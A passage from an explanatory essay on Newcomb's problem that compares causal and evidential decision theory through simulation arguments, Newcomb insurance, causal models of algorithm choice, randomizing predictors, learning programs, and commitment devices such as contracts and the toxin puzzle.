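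This adds to the original problem, in which Clara cares only about money but it is unspecified whether a copy of her would care about the original's money. The addition is modest, because if Clara has a 50% chance of being the simulation, the simulated Clara would need to value a dollar for the real Clara only about 1/800 as much as a dollar for herself.

The assumption that the simulation is conscious is more open to doubt. If Clara is sure a simulation would have no experiences, she knows she isn't one, and Neal agrees that CDT then recommends taking both boxes. The simulation also has to be realistic enough to fool the person inside it. If the simulated Clara noticed flaws in her surroundings, she could take one box while the real Clara took both, and the predictor would often be wrong.

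If Neal is right, CDT recommends that Clara take both boxes when the predictor sorted her into a category but only one when it simulated her. Neal also thinks that only a simulation could be almost never wrong. If so, the common feeling that one-boxing is obviously right against such an accurate predictor doesn't favor EDT over CDT, because both recommend one box there. Neal's view also implies that the advice to take both boxes "if you are free" can be wrong by CDT's own standard.

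### Several simulations

The argument becomes less tidy if the predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority. Clara should now put the chance that she is real at 1/4. If she is one of the simulations, her choice matters only when the other two disagree. Let p be the probability with which she and all her copies take one box. The chance that the other two disagree is then 2p(1 − p), so the causal gain from taking one box is

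(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000.

Neal looks for a value of p at which the gain is zero, so that Clara has no reason to change her policy, and finds one at about 0.99983. Taking one box with that probability earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box, because the real Clara occasionally gets the extra $1,000 and the majority hardly ever changes.

The formula also has a worse solution, in which every copy takes both boxes. If Clara expects all her copies to do this, p is 0 and the gain is −$250. Her single vote can't change the majority, so CDT tells her to take both too. If every copy reasons this way, the real Clara leaves with $1,000. Believing that she may be a simulation therefore allows a follower of CDT to reach the best policy but doesn't guarantee it.

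Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer examine how far this approach extends in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). The "ex ante optimal policy" is the one that would have been best to adopt in advance, and "anthropics" concerns what people should believe about their own place in the world. The paper shows that, under certain conditions and with suitable anthropic beliefs, the ex ante optimal policy is among those CDT allows.

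It cites a 2016 result, "In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy". Roughly, the result covers agents that remember nothing from one decision to the next and influence the world only through their acts. SIA, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to possibilities containing more copies of the person. For these agents, CDT can accept every policy UDT selects, given SIA. The result doesn't include the reverse, and the case of Clara's three simulations suggests why the reverse can fail.

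### Newcomb insurance

Two-boxers often tell one-boxers, "You could have done better." Whatever the predictor did, a one-boxer would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and she knew this beforehand. Ahmed designed a two-stage problem, Newcomb insurance, to show that the same complaint applies to followers of CDT.

In the first stage, the clear box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that Clara would take one box and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. In the second stage, before anyone opens the opaque box, Clara must bet on whether the forecast was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

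| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

With a 90% accurate predictor, betting "right" is worth 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75 = $15, and betting "wrong" is worth −$15. So under both CDT and EDT, Clara should bet "right" once she has chosen her boxes. A follower of CDT can foresee this in the first stage, so she should take one box if she thinks the predictor probably forecast one, and two if she thinks it probably forecast two.

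Either way she ends up with a sequence of choices that is certain to do worse than another. Whatever the forecast was, one box with a bet on "right" pays $50 less than two boxes with a bet on "wrong", and two boxes with a bet on "right" pays $50 less than one box with a bet on "wrong". Ahmed accepts that EDT has the same fault, since it recommends one box and a bet on "right". He concludes only that "You could have done better" gives no reason to prefer CDT.

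Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, answers that the complaint is fair about a single choice but not about a sequence. Clara should make the most of what she controls, and in the first stage she doesn't control her later bet, so she should treat it like somebody else's act. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better by both cooperating, but neither could have brought that about alone. If Clara made both choices at once, she would control the whole sequence, and Schwarz agrees that CDT would then judge each of the four rows as a single option.

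The average winnings support him to some extent. At 90% accuracy, people who take one box and bet "right" average $105. People who take two boxes and bet "wrong" average −$5, even though that sequence is certain to beat the first by $50, so Clara would be unwise to envy them. But two-boxers can't rely much on these figures, because they have already denied that such averages show which act is rational.

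Neal answers that nobody could set up the problem without a detailed simulation. Suppose Clara uses CDT to choose a whole sequence in advance. She rules out both bets on "right" because each does worse than another row. If she then leans toward one box, she thinks the forecast was probably one box, which makes two boxes with a bet on "wrong" look better. Once she leans toward two, she thinks the forecast was probably two, which makes one box look better again.

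Neal imagines her with a button that switches her provisional choice and a hidden timer that makes the choice final at some point in the last ten minutes. She keeps pressing the button, so her final choice depends on exactly when the timer runs out. A predictor that relies on categories can't predict that choice accurately enough to make betting "right" a good idea. A predictor that simulated her in detail might be accurate enough, but then she could be the simulation. Neal calculates that CDT and EDT would then both favor taking one box and betting "right", which is worth close to $125 if the simulation is nearly perfect.

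This doesn't fully answer Ahmed. The button-pressing comes from trying to choose both stages at once, but his argument concerns someone who decides one stage at a time and takes her later bet as given. Neal grants that she apparently can settle on a choice. A two-boxer therefore needs Schwarz's answer to deal with her case. Schwarz accepts the drawback that a follower of CDT may prefer one plan when she considers the two stages together and carry out another when she takes them in turn, although her desires haven't changed and she has learned nothing unexpected in between.

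## Comparing decision algorithms by what they earn

Clara's winnings depend on which boxes she takes and on what the predictor forecast. By Friday she can change only which boxes she takes, but a different decision algorithm on Wednesday might have changed both her choice and the forecast. We can compare two algorithms by imagining that someone gives Clara one or the other before the scan, then working out what she would do, what the predictor would forecast, and how much she could expect to win.

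Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that people who argue about Newcomb's problem often claim one theory outperforms another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. The familiar averages of $900,000 for one-boxers and $101,000 for two-boxers describe people who already take one box or two. They don't define good performance, and they may be a poor guide to what would happen to Clara if someone changed her algorithm. Similarly, people who walk with a stick have worse hips than people who don't, but giving someone a stick won't damage her hips.

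Sjölander, a statistician, asks which decision theory a policymaker should promote, perhaps through education, to influence how people decide. He scores each theory by the average payoff people would get if the policymaker made everyone follow it.

### Setting the algorithm

Sjölander writes an equation for everything that varies from person to person. Clara's algorithm depends on background facts about her, such as her age, sex and education. Her act depends on those facts, her algorithm and her beliefs. The forecast depends on the background facts and possibly on her algorithm. Her payoff is M if the predictor forecast one-boxing, plus K if she takes both boxes. Neither the act nor the forecast appears in the other's equation, because the forecast comes first and Clara doesn't know what it was.

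To set her algorithm, delete the equation for where it came from, put in the algorithm to be tested, and leave the other equations alone. Let y₁ be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if she has a one-boxing algorithm, and y₂ the probability that it does so if she has a two-boxing one. Her expected payoffs are

one-boxing algorithm: M × (1 − y₁)

two-boxing algorithm: M × (1 − y₂) + K.

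The first minus the second is M × (y₂ − y₁) − K. Sjölander writes Δ for y₂ − y₁, which is how much the forecast responds to her algorithm. So the one-boxing algorithm earns more exactly when

Δ > K/M,

which is 0.001 with these sums. If Δ is 0.01, changing her from a two-boxing algorithm to a one-boxing one raises the chance of a full box by one percentage point. That is worth $10,000, and she gives up $1,000 for it, so she gains $9,000 on average.

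A predictor could reach a Δ of 0.01 with very little insight into Clara. Sjölander suggests that people's algorithms might affect their eye movements, body language or brain activity. Suppose these signs fully reveal the algorithm of one person in a hundred and nothing about the algorithms of the other ninety-nine. Then Δ is 0.01, no matter how the predictor makes its other forecasts.

A follower of CDT can accept this whole calculation. Someone sets Clara's algorithm before the predictor examines her, so any influence on the forecast runs forward in time. Burgess's advice to commit on Monday to taking one box relies on the same kind of influence.

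### The same accuracy with different responsiveness

Suppose the predictor reads Clara's algorithm and is right with probability R whichever algorithm she has. Then y₂ is R, y₁ is 1 − R, and Δ is 2R − 1. The one-boxing algorithm earns more when 2R − 1 exceeds 0.001, or equivalently when R exceeds 0.5005, which is also the threshold above which EDT recommends taking one box. At R = 0.9, Δ is 0.8 and the one-boxing algorithm earns $799,000 more.

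The category predictor from the earlier example, which looks only at people's age and education and fills half the boxes, also has an R of 0.9. But giving Clara a different algorithm wouldn't change her age or education, so the forecast would stay the same and Δ is 0.

| | Predictor reads the algorithm | Predictor uses age and education |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, R | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average for people who now take one box | $900,000 | $900,000 |
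| Average for people who now take both | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| Responsiveness, Δ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average if everyone had a one-boxing algorithm | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Average if everyone had a two-boxing algorithm | $101,000 | $501,000 |

These two predictors have indistinguishable records. The difference appears only when someone's algorithm changes. With the second predictor, half the boxes are full whatever algorithm people have, so a two-boxing algorithm earns $1,000 more than a one-boxing algorithm.

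EDT's test for taking one box looks almost the same as the test for having a one-boxing algorithm, because both require a gap to exceed K/M. EDT's gap, 2R − 1, is between people who take different acts, and is 0.8 for both predictors here. Δ is the gap between what the forecast would be under two algorithms, and it can't be worked out from the predictor's record. So Clara needs to know how the predictor works, as well as how often it is right, to tell which algorithm would earn more.

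However, the two-boxing algorithm keeps its advantage only if Δ is below a thousandth. If the predictor interviews Clara about her education and her manner gives it even a slight clue to how she decides, the one-boxing algorithm may earn more. Her education could also be a clue, because how a person decides may influence what she chooses to study. A predictor that works from a file of birth dates is a safer example of Δ = 0 than one that meets people.

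Δ also depends on whose algorithm changes. In Sjölander's model, each person's forecast depends only on facts about her. But a predictor that uses categories has to learn how people in each category choose, and it may update its figures. Suppose a country teaches all its children to take one box. At its next survey, the predictor would find one-boxers in every category and start filling everyone's box. So Δ would be close to 1 for the policymaker who changed the whole country, but 0 for a single pupil who missed the lesson and took both boxes. The policymaker would be right to teach one-boxing, even though that pupil would leave with $1,000 more than her classmates.

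### Perfect prediction and the choice of algorithm

Some writers in the debate of late 2025 held that perfect prediction does not affect the choice of algorithm. They also assumed that a one-boxing algorithm is the better one to have, but that depends on what "perfect" means.

Suppose that everyone who grew up north of a river takes one box, everyone who grew up south of it takes both, and the predictor bases its predictions only on where people grew up. It has never been wrong. Clara is from the south, but someone gives her a one-boxing algorithm before the examination. The predictor leaves her box empty and she gets nothing, whereas a two-boxing algorithm would have earned her $1,000. If she were from the north, she would get $1,000,000 with a one-boxing algorithm and $1,001,000 with a two-boxing one. So R was 1 before anyone changed her algorithm, but Δ is 0.

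The comparison therefore requires a predictor that would still have been right if Clara had had a different algorithm. If the predictor's information includes the algorithm she ends up with, Δ is 1 and a one-boxing algorithm earns $999,000 more. But if the predictor scans her on Sunday and she chooses her algorithm on Monday, her choice comes too late to influence the forecast, however well the predictor foresaw it. She is then in the same position on Monday as she was on Friday in the original story. EDT and CDT would disagree about which algorithm she should choose for this one problem, just as they disagree about the boxes.

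### Algorithms that randomize

An algorithm can also take one box with some probability p, by tossing a coin or firing a photon at a mirror. Its earnings then depend on how the predictor treats people who leave their choice to chance. Assume the predictor knows p exactly but can't foresee the outcome of the coin toss or photon.

Under Nozick's rule, which leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomizes, Clara averages (1 − p) × K. That is always less than she would get by taking both boxes. Neal finds the rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while thinking about the problem.

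A different rule comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If Clara will take one box with probability p, says Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the box with the same probability p. The forecast and the coin are independent, so her expected payoff is

p² × M + p(1 − p) × (M + K) + (1 − p)² × K = p × M + (1 − p) × K.

Every extra percentage point of one-boxing adds $9,990, and she does best to take one box every time. Aaronson uses the formula to show that nobody can escape the problem by flipping a coin. True quantum randomness doesn't help either, because the predictor needs only the probability. (Neal points out that the predictor's accuracy can be as low as 50% under this rule, which happens when p is one half.)

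Under a third rule, the predictor predicts whichever act is more likely. If Clara takes one box 51% of the time, she always gets the $1,000,000, and 49% of the time she also gets the $1,000, so she averages $1,000,490. As p falls toward one half, her average rises toward $1,000,500, which is more than the $1,000,000 she would earn by always taking one box.

| Chance of taking one box | Nozick's rule | Aaronson's rule | Likelier act |
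|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 51% | $490 | $510,490 | $1,000,490 |
| 49% | $510 | $490,510 | $510 |
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

On Sjölander's general approach, each percentage point of probability that Clara moves from one-boxing to two-boxing gains her $10 and costs her M times whatever it adds to the chance of a two-boxing forecast. Under Aaronson's rule, each point costs $10,000. Under Nozick's rule, the slightest move away from certain one-boxing costs the whole million. Under the rule of the likelier act, moving toward two-boxing is free until its probability reaches one half, when it costs the whole million.

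For cases in between, Sjölander says the best algorithm randomizes at the point where the gain and the cost of a small change in the probability of one-boxing are equal. But at some such points the agent does worse than she would on either side. Neal's predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority has two such points. One is the probability of one-boxing that Neal found, just below 1. The other is 0.00017, where the agent averages $999.92, eight cents less than if she always took both boxes.

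Randomizing makes little difference to the comparison. Under these three rules, it adds at most about $500 to an algorithm's earnings, and only if the algorithm is more likely to take one box than two.

### Programs that face the problem

In a May 2026 experiment, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues had a computer program choose how often to take one box (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). The program uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns from rewards. It is also "infra-Bayesian", which means roughly that where it has no basis for assigning probabilities, it judges a policy by the worst outcome it considers possible.

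The clear box always held $1, and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The predictor read the program's probability of one-boxing, p, and forecast one-boxing with probability

p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R).

The predictor forecast one box with probability R if the program always took one box, and with probability 1 − R if it always took both. The difference between these probabilities, Δ, was therefore 2R − 1. With K/M at one tenth, a one-boxing algorithm should earn more than a two-boxing one when R is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, the program averages $5.50 whatever the value of p.

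The program took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below the calculated threshold of 0.55 and one box when it was above, and its average reward over 1,000 rounds matched the best possible. But it had nothing to learn, because the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. They had also built a predictor that reads the program's policy, so Δ could not have been 0 at a high accuracy. The experiment confirms that the program can do the calculation, but does not show which kind of predictor Clara faces.

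Aryal and colleagues say the program outperforms agents that follow classical decision theories. It does beat CDT above 0.55, but they acknowledge that a follower of EDT would also take one box. They object that EDT models the causes in the problem wrongly and may choose badly in similar problems.

Programs that learn from experience can end up with either answer. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that ordinary learning programs came to choose the act with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem, and explains that they did so because they maximize their total expected reward. But Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others about programs that learn a value for each act. When rewards depend on such a program's policy, the program can settle only on a policy to which it still assigns the highest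 value after the environment has responded to that policy. It may therefore never reach the policy that earns the most.

Aaronson's rule gives a simple example. Suppose a program takes one box 80% of the time, so the predictor fills the box 80% of the time. Over many rounds, taking one box pays $800,000 on average and taking both pays $801,000, so the program starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both averages fall, but taking both still pays $1,000 more. The program eventually takes both boxes every time and earns $1,000 a round. It would have earned $1,000,000 a round by always taking one, but it never compared the two policies as wholes. The program in the 2026 experiment does make that comparison.

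### More than one problem

A decision algorithm applies to many problems besides Newcomb's, so one that earns an extra $799,000 there might lose money elsewhere. The usual example is Susan's problem, the smoking lesion.

Susan's problem can be given the same payoffs as Clara's, with smoking worth $1,000 to her and escaping cancer worth $1,000,000. Half the population has the lesion, and only they get cancer. Among smokers, 90% have the lesion, compared with 10% of non-smokers. Non-smokers therefore average $900,000 and smokers $101,000, so EDT, applied to these figures alone, recommends not smoking. But a person's decision algorithm doesn't affect whether she has the lesion. People would average $500,000 if everyone had an algorithm that led them to abstain, and $501,000 if everyone had one that led them to smoke. These averages are the same as for the predictor that uses age and education,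 with the lesion in place of an empty box.

The result also holds in Neal's version of the problem, in which the lesion works by making people follow CDT, because giving Susan a different theory would not remove the lesion she was born with. Sjölander proves more generally that if people's beliefs are correct, and the theory they follow affects their payoff only through what they do, then a population that follows CDT earns at least as much as one that follows EDT. This result does not apply to Newcomb's problem when the predictor can detect the theory itself, because the theory then also affects the payoff through the forecast.

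Sjölander also argues that CDT isn't the best theory even for the smoking lesion. As he defines it, CDT recommends that everyone do what would be best on average in the population. Suppose smoking is better for 60% of people and worse for the other 40%. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and only 60% get their better outcome. If each person instead does what is best for her, everyone gets their better outcome. Sjölander calls this "personal decision theory" and suspects that some writers already mean this by "CDT". In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking both boxes, so its followers earn exactly what CDT's followers do.

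Defenders of EDT can try to avoid the loss in Susan's case with the tickle defense, which relies on her noticing her craving. But if, as Huttegger argues, this kind of self-examination can also break the link between act and forecast in Newcomb's problem, EDT will agree with CDT and recommend taking both boxes there, and its followers will lose the $799,000. To come out ahead in both problems, they need the defense to work for cravings but fail for whatever the predictor measured.

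Without the tickle defense, which theory earns more overall depends on how often people meet each problem. EDT gains $799,000 when the predictor reads the algorithm with 90% accuracy and loses $1,000 in each case like Susan's, so it earns more overall if more than one problem in 800 is of the first kind. Nobody knows the proportion, but habits that accompany an illness without causing it are much more common than predictors that fill boxes. Someone who gives every problem in the philosophical literature equal weight will get a different ranking from someone who counts the decisions in an ordinary life.

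There are other candidates besides these two theories. In a third problem, both boxes are transparent, so Clara can see whether the million is there before she chooses. Under either CDT or EDT, she takes both boxes, because her choice can't be evidence about contents she can already see. But if the predictor reads her algorithm with 90% accuracy, she would earn far more with an algorithm that takes only the large box, whatever it contains.

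| | CDT | EDT | An algorithm that one-boxes and smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, algorithm read at R = 0.9 | $101,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| The same with both boxes transparent | $101,000 | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| Smoking lesion | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed FDT with cases like these in mind. According to the philosopher Schwarz, they think a pattern of behavior should be judged rational or not by how good it is for the agent, and that people who take one transparent box fare better than people who take both. Schwarz doesn't dispute that those who take one box end up richer, but he thinks taking both is rational in that case because it is certain to pay $1,000 more.

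### Which problems are a fair test

For any decision algorithm, someone can design a problem in which it loses. A predictor could offer $1,000,000 to everyone who follows CDT and nothing to anyone else, or pay people for deciding without using logarithms. Earnings in these problems depend on which algorithms the predictor chooses to reward, so they don't show which algorithm is better at making decisions.

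Yudkowsky therefore restricts the comparison to problems that reward an agent for what she does and not for how she decides. Two-boxers often compare Newcomb's predictor to a superintelligence that gives a million dollars to anyone who believes the sky is green. The restriction rules out the superintelligence, because it rewards a belief regardless of what the person does. Newcomb's problem is allowed, on his view, because Clara's payoff doesn't depend on whether she takes one box after studying EDT, after studying FDT, or because she dislikes clear plastic.

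Sjölander builds a similar condition into his model. He assumes that if two theories always lead to the same act, the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing whichever of them a person follows. His result therefore covers every algorithm that always takes one box or always takes both, not only EDT and CDT. He accepts that the condition might fail, for example if followers of CDT are more "opaque" to the predictor than other two-boxers. They would then find the box full at a different rate, although they take the same boxes. A brain scanner that reads some ways of thinking better than others would make Newcomb's problem an unfair test by Yudkowsky's standard.

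Nozick's rule about randomizing is a borderline case. It penalizes people for tossing a coin, which looks like a penalty for how they decide. But the rule depends only on an algorithm's probability of taking one box, which can also count as part of what the algorithm does.

*coherent care*, a post on the LessWrong forum, also argues that some decision problems are "wrong", but it starts from a different idea of an agent. On its account, an agent is a collection of related decisions that share a continuing purpose, so it is a mistake to treat a decision problem as a single choice, even if the problem contains only one. Someone who accepts this would want to know what Clara's other decisions are like before using her choice of boxes to rank algorithms.

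Two-boxers can object that Yudkowsky's restriction favors his own answer. Clara's payoff depends on both what she does and what the predictor expected her to do, so of two people who both take two boxes, one can leave with $1,001,000 and the other with $1,000. The definition of fairness largely determines which algorithm earns more. If a fair problem is one in which an algorithm can affect the payoff only through the act, Newcomb's problem is unfair whenever Δ is above 0. Sjölander's theorem applies to the problems that remain, and in those CDT earns at least as much as EDT. If a forecast of the act counts as part of "what she does", Newcomb's problem is fair, and an algorithm that takes its influence on the forecast into account will earn more than CDT.

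## Checking whether the better algorithm can be adopted

When a predictor reads algorithms and is right 90% of the time, an agent with a one-boxing algorithm earns $799,000 more on average than one with a two-boxing algorithm. That comparison assumed that someone could simply give Clara an algorithm before the scan. In practice, someone needs a way to change her algorithm, and the change has to last until Friday, when a follower of CDT will want the extra $1,000.

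A programmer who writes the agent can commit it to an algorithm more reliably than anyone else. If a one-boxing program cannot revise its own code, it will take one box whatever happens later, and a predictor can confirm this by reading the code. A program that keeps learning is less reliable. In the earlier example, a program that began by taking one box 80% of the time ended up always taking both.

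Nobody can write Clara's code, but she can limit what she will be able to do. She could pay a guard to keep her away from the clear box, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the ability to commit irrevocably to a future plan "binding". If the guard does his job, it doesn't matter whether Clara changes her mind, and the predictor only needs to know about the guard to predict her choice.

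### A $2,000 penalty

Suppose Clara signs a contract on Tuesday that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes on Friday. She can still take both boxes, but the penalty makes doing so a worse deal.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both and pay the fine | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Taking one box now pays $1,000 more in each column. If p is the chance that the opaque box is full, then under CDT

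U(one box) = p × M

U(two boxes) = p × M + $1,000 − $2,000 = p × M − $1,000.

CDT therefore recommends taking one box on Friday, so Clara can do that and avoid the fine without giving up CDT. If Wednesday's scan detects the contract and the predictor is still 90% accurate, she can expect $900,000 instead of $101,000.

If Clara signs on Thursday, after the scan, she can expect p × M with the contract and p × M + $1,000 without it, so signing costs her $1,000. She would lose the same amount by signing on Tuesday if the predictor worked only from a file of birth dates. The contract can help only if she signs it before the predictor gathers its information and that information includes some trace of the contract, such as her knowledge that she signed.

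The expected fine also has to exceed the $1,000 she would gain by taking both boxes. A $600 fine would still leave her $400 better off taking both. A $2,000 fine that a court would collect only 40% of the time has an expected cost of $800, which is also too little.

Whoever would receive the fine might waive it, too. If it would go to Clara's neighbor, she could offer him $500 on Friday to tear up the contract. He would get $500 instead of nothing, and she would keep the other $500 of her gain from taking both boxes. If the predictor can foresee that he would accept, the contract won't get her the million, so she needs a neighbor who would refuse.

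Followers of EDT don't need a contract in Newcomb's problem, but they can need one in other problems. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a trial that randomly gives half its subjects a "chocolate" soda and the other half a "vanilla" one. Each soda creates an unconscious desire for ice cream of that flavor. People who got the chocolate soda receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of those who choose each flavor of ice cream, 90% drank the matching soda.

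After drinking her soda, a follower of EDT values chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. Before drinking, a binding choice of flavor would be no evidence of which soda she will get, so binding herself to chocolate is worth $500,000 and to vanilla $501,000. She should pay up to $1,000 to bind herself to vanilla.

Meacham gives another example, Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A follower of EDT will take both boxes once she sees what they contain, so she should bind herself to taking one box before she looks. Under EDT, this is still useful after the predictor has scanned her, because binding herself is evidence that the predictor expected her to take one box. Under CDT, it helps only if she does it before the scan.

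### Habits and resolutions

Training is weaker than a contract. Parents or teachers can start it years before the scan, and an adult can try to train herself. Halperin suggests imposing a moral code on yourself now, in case you ever meet such a predictor. The predictor might detect the training in Clara's history, perhaps from whether she keeps inconvenient promises when nobody is watching.

Habits often work by keeping a question from coming up. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* emphasizes cases where people stick to an earlier intention without deliberating, because they have sensible habits about when to reconsider. But Clara has paper, a pencil and plenty of time, so she will probably reconsider. If she does, her training can stop her from taking both boxes only if breaking the habit would bother her more than losing $1,000. That may be true of some people, but not of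 someone who cares only about the money, as the problem assumes.

Resolving in her head to follow the better algorithm is the weakest way for her to adopt it, because she can easily make the resolution on Monday and drop it on Friday. A brain scan might detect the resolution, but a good predictor would also look for signs that she won't keep it.

Yudkowsky imagines that people had evolved an ability, perhaps to help them stick to diets, to make resolutions that they carry out without reconsidering. Making such a resolution before the scan would be like pressing a button that commits you to taking one box, and he says that every decision theory would recommend it. Clara has no such ability. She may not even be able to sincerely resolve on Monday to do something on Friday that she expects she will then have good reason not to do.

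### The toxin puzzle

This is the difficulty in the toxin puzzle, which Spohn and Burgess interpreted in opposite ways. In the original version, Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin the next day, whether or not you then drink it. The toxin would make you ill for a day. If you win, the money reaches your account by 10 a.m., hours before you would drink.

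You can't plan to intend to drink, collect the money and then change your mind, because if that is your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink. You might instead decide that you really will drink the toxin, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by the time you drink, the money will already be in your account or not, so drinking can't help you get it. If you expect to act on that reasoning tomorrow, you still don't intend to drink.

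Your son suggests giving yourself a strong enough incentive to drink. You could promise to drink to someone who would never release you from the promise, or sign away all your assets to a political party you hate if you don't drink. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's contract forbids such incentives and hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention. As midnight approaches, you are muttering "I will drink that toxin" through gritted teeth.

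Kavka concludes that people can't form intentions at will, just as they can't believe whatever they like. On his view, an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting. You have a million reasons to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will have won the money or not, whether or not you drink.
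2. So you will have no good reason to drink, and a substantial reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. You can't intend to do something if you believe you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
5. So you can't form the intention, and you can't win the money.

The philosopher David Gauthier rejects step 2. Mintoff (2022) quotes Gauthier's test for commitments in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*. It can be rational to make a commitment and stick to it, even if another act would by then be better for you, provided you expect your life to go better than if you had made no commitment. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so by this test you should drink. Likewise, if Clara resolved on Monday to take one box, she can expect $900,000 by sticking to her resolution, compared with $101,000 if she had never made it.

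Some commitments fail Gauthier's test. As MacIntosh (2022) summarizes his view, it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect to end up worse off by doing so than if you had never formed it. If the boxes were transparent and Clara saw that the large one was empty, keeping her resolution would leave her with nothing instead of $1,000, so she could drop it.

Levy thinks Gauthier's argument fails. It may be rational to get yourself to do something irrational later, but that wouldn't make the later act rational. He also rejects the idea that you owe it to yourself to drink because you promised yourself you would, since you made that promise for your own benefit and by the afternoon drinking would only hurt you.

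To adopt the algorithm, though, Clara only has to believe Gauthier. If she sincerely accepts his test on Monday, she expects to leave the $1,000 on Friday, so she can form the intention. But she can't make herself accept the test just because doing so would be profitable, which is the same problem as in the toxin puzzle, with a belief in place of the intention.

Step 4 has critics too. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, imagined a man called Ted, whose case Rudy-Hiller (2019) describes in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*. Ted is under a curse that makes him drink any toxin put near him, and he can choose only whether to do so intentionally. His intentions also last until he finds a sufficient reason to drop them. He can therefore intend to drink and win the million, although he will have no good reason to drink. Mele concludes that the rest of us can't form this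 intention because we believe we won't even try to drink. Rudy-Hiller thinks the deeper explanation is that we expect to have no motive that could explain our drinking intentionally.

Ted succeeds because he would gain nothing by dropping his intention, whereas Clara would gain $1,000 by dropping hers. A fine of exactly $1,000 for dropping it would cancel that gain and put her in a position more like Ted's.

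Bratman proposes a condition for sticking to a plan, which is that at the end you would be glad if you had stuck to it and would regret it if you hadn't (lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009). A resolution to stop after one glass of wine often meets this condition. A resolution to drink the toxin seems not to meet it, because afterwards you would be ill for nothing. Clara's resolution also seems not to meet it if she follows CDT, because she wouldn't regret leaving with $1,001,000.

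She might still keep the resolution by never reopening the question. Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009) distinguishes two rules for forming intentions. The stricter rule forbids forming an intention that you believe you should revise if you reconsidered it. The weaker rule forbids it only if you believe that you should both reconsider the intention and revise it. Under the weaker rule, a follower of CDT could resolve to take one box if she had a good reason not to reconsider on Friday. It is hard to see what that reason would be, since reconsidering would do her no harm and could earn her $1,000.

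The toxin puzzle differs from Newcomb's problem in important ways. The billionaire pays for an intention even if it is gone by the next morning, while Newcomb's predictor tries to forecast what Clara will finally do. In the toxin puzzle, you can check your bank balance before deciding whether to drink, so drinking gives you no new evidence about the money, and EDT also advises against it. In that respect the puzzle is closer to the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Unlike the toxin puzzle, Newcomb's problem allows outside incentives, so if Clara can't form the intention to one-box on her own, she can have a lawyer set up an incentive to do it.

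### Saying "I commit"

Announcing a commitment doesn't create one, though people often treat the two as the same. Suppose Clara tells her friends on Tuesday, "I'm committed to one box." Whether she is depends on what would happen if she reached for both boxes on Friday. If nothing would stop her, penalize her or make her reluctant, she has only told her friends about a plan. The muttering in Kavka's story fails for the same reason. Betting a friend $2,000 that she will take one box would commit her, because the bet would work like the contract.

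Announcing a commitment can matter when the other party can't read minds. Yudkowsky discusses a game by the philosopher Edward McClennen in which one player moves first and will cooperate only if she expects the second player to cooperate too. The second player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If he silently resolves to cooperate and she doesn't trust him, he gets 1. To get 3, he has to commit to cooperating and convince her that he has. Clara only has to commit, because her predictor scans brains.

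The online post *Newcomb's paradox complete solution* bases its advice on what a person can do. If she can set her brain state before the scan and later act against it, she should become a one-boxer for the scan and then take both boxes. If she can set it but not act against it, she should become a one-boxer and take one. If she can't set it but can still choose freely, she should take both. The post argues that people are in the second position, because nobody can put herself in the required state without truly believing in one-boxing, and anyone who believes in it will take one box. This may be too optimistic about people's ability to set their brain state, since the toxin puzzle suggests that someone who wants the belief only for the money may be unable to form it.

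### Becoming a one-boxing agent

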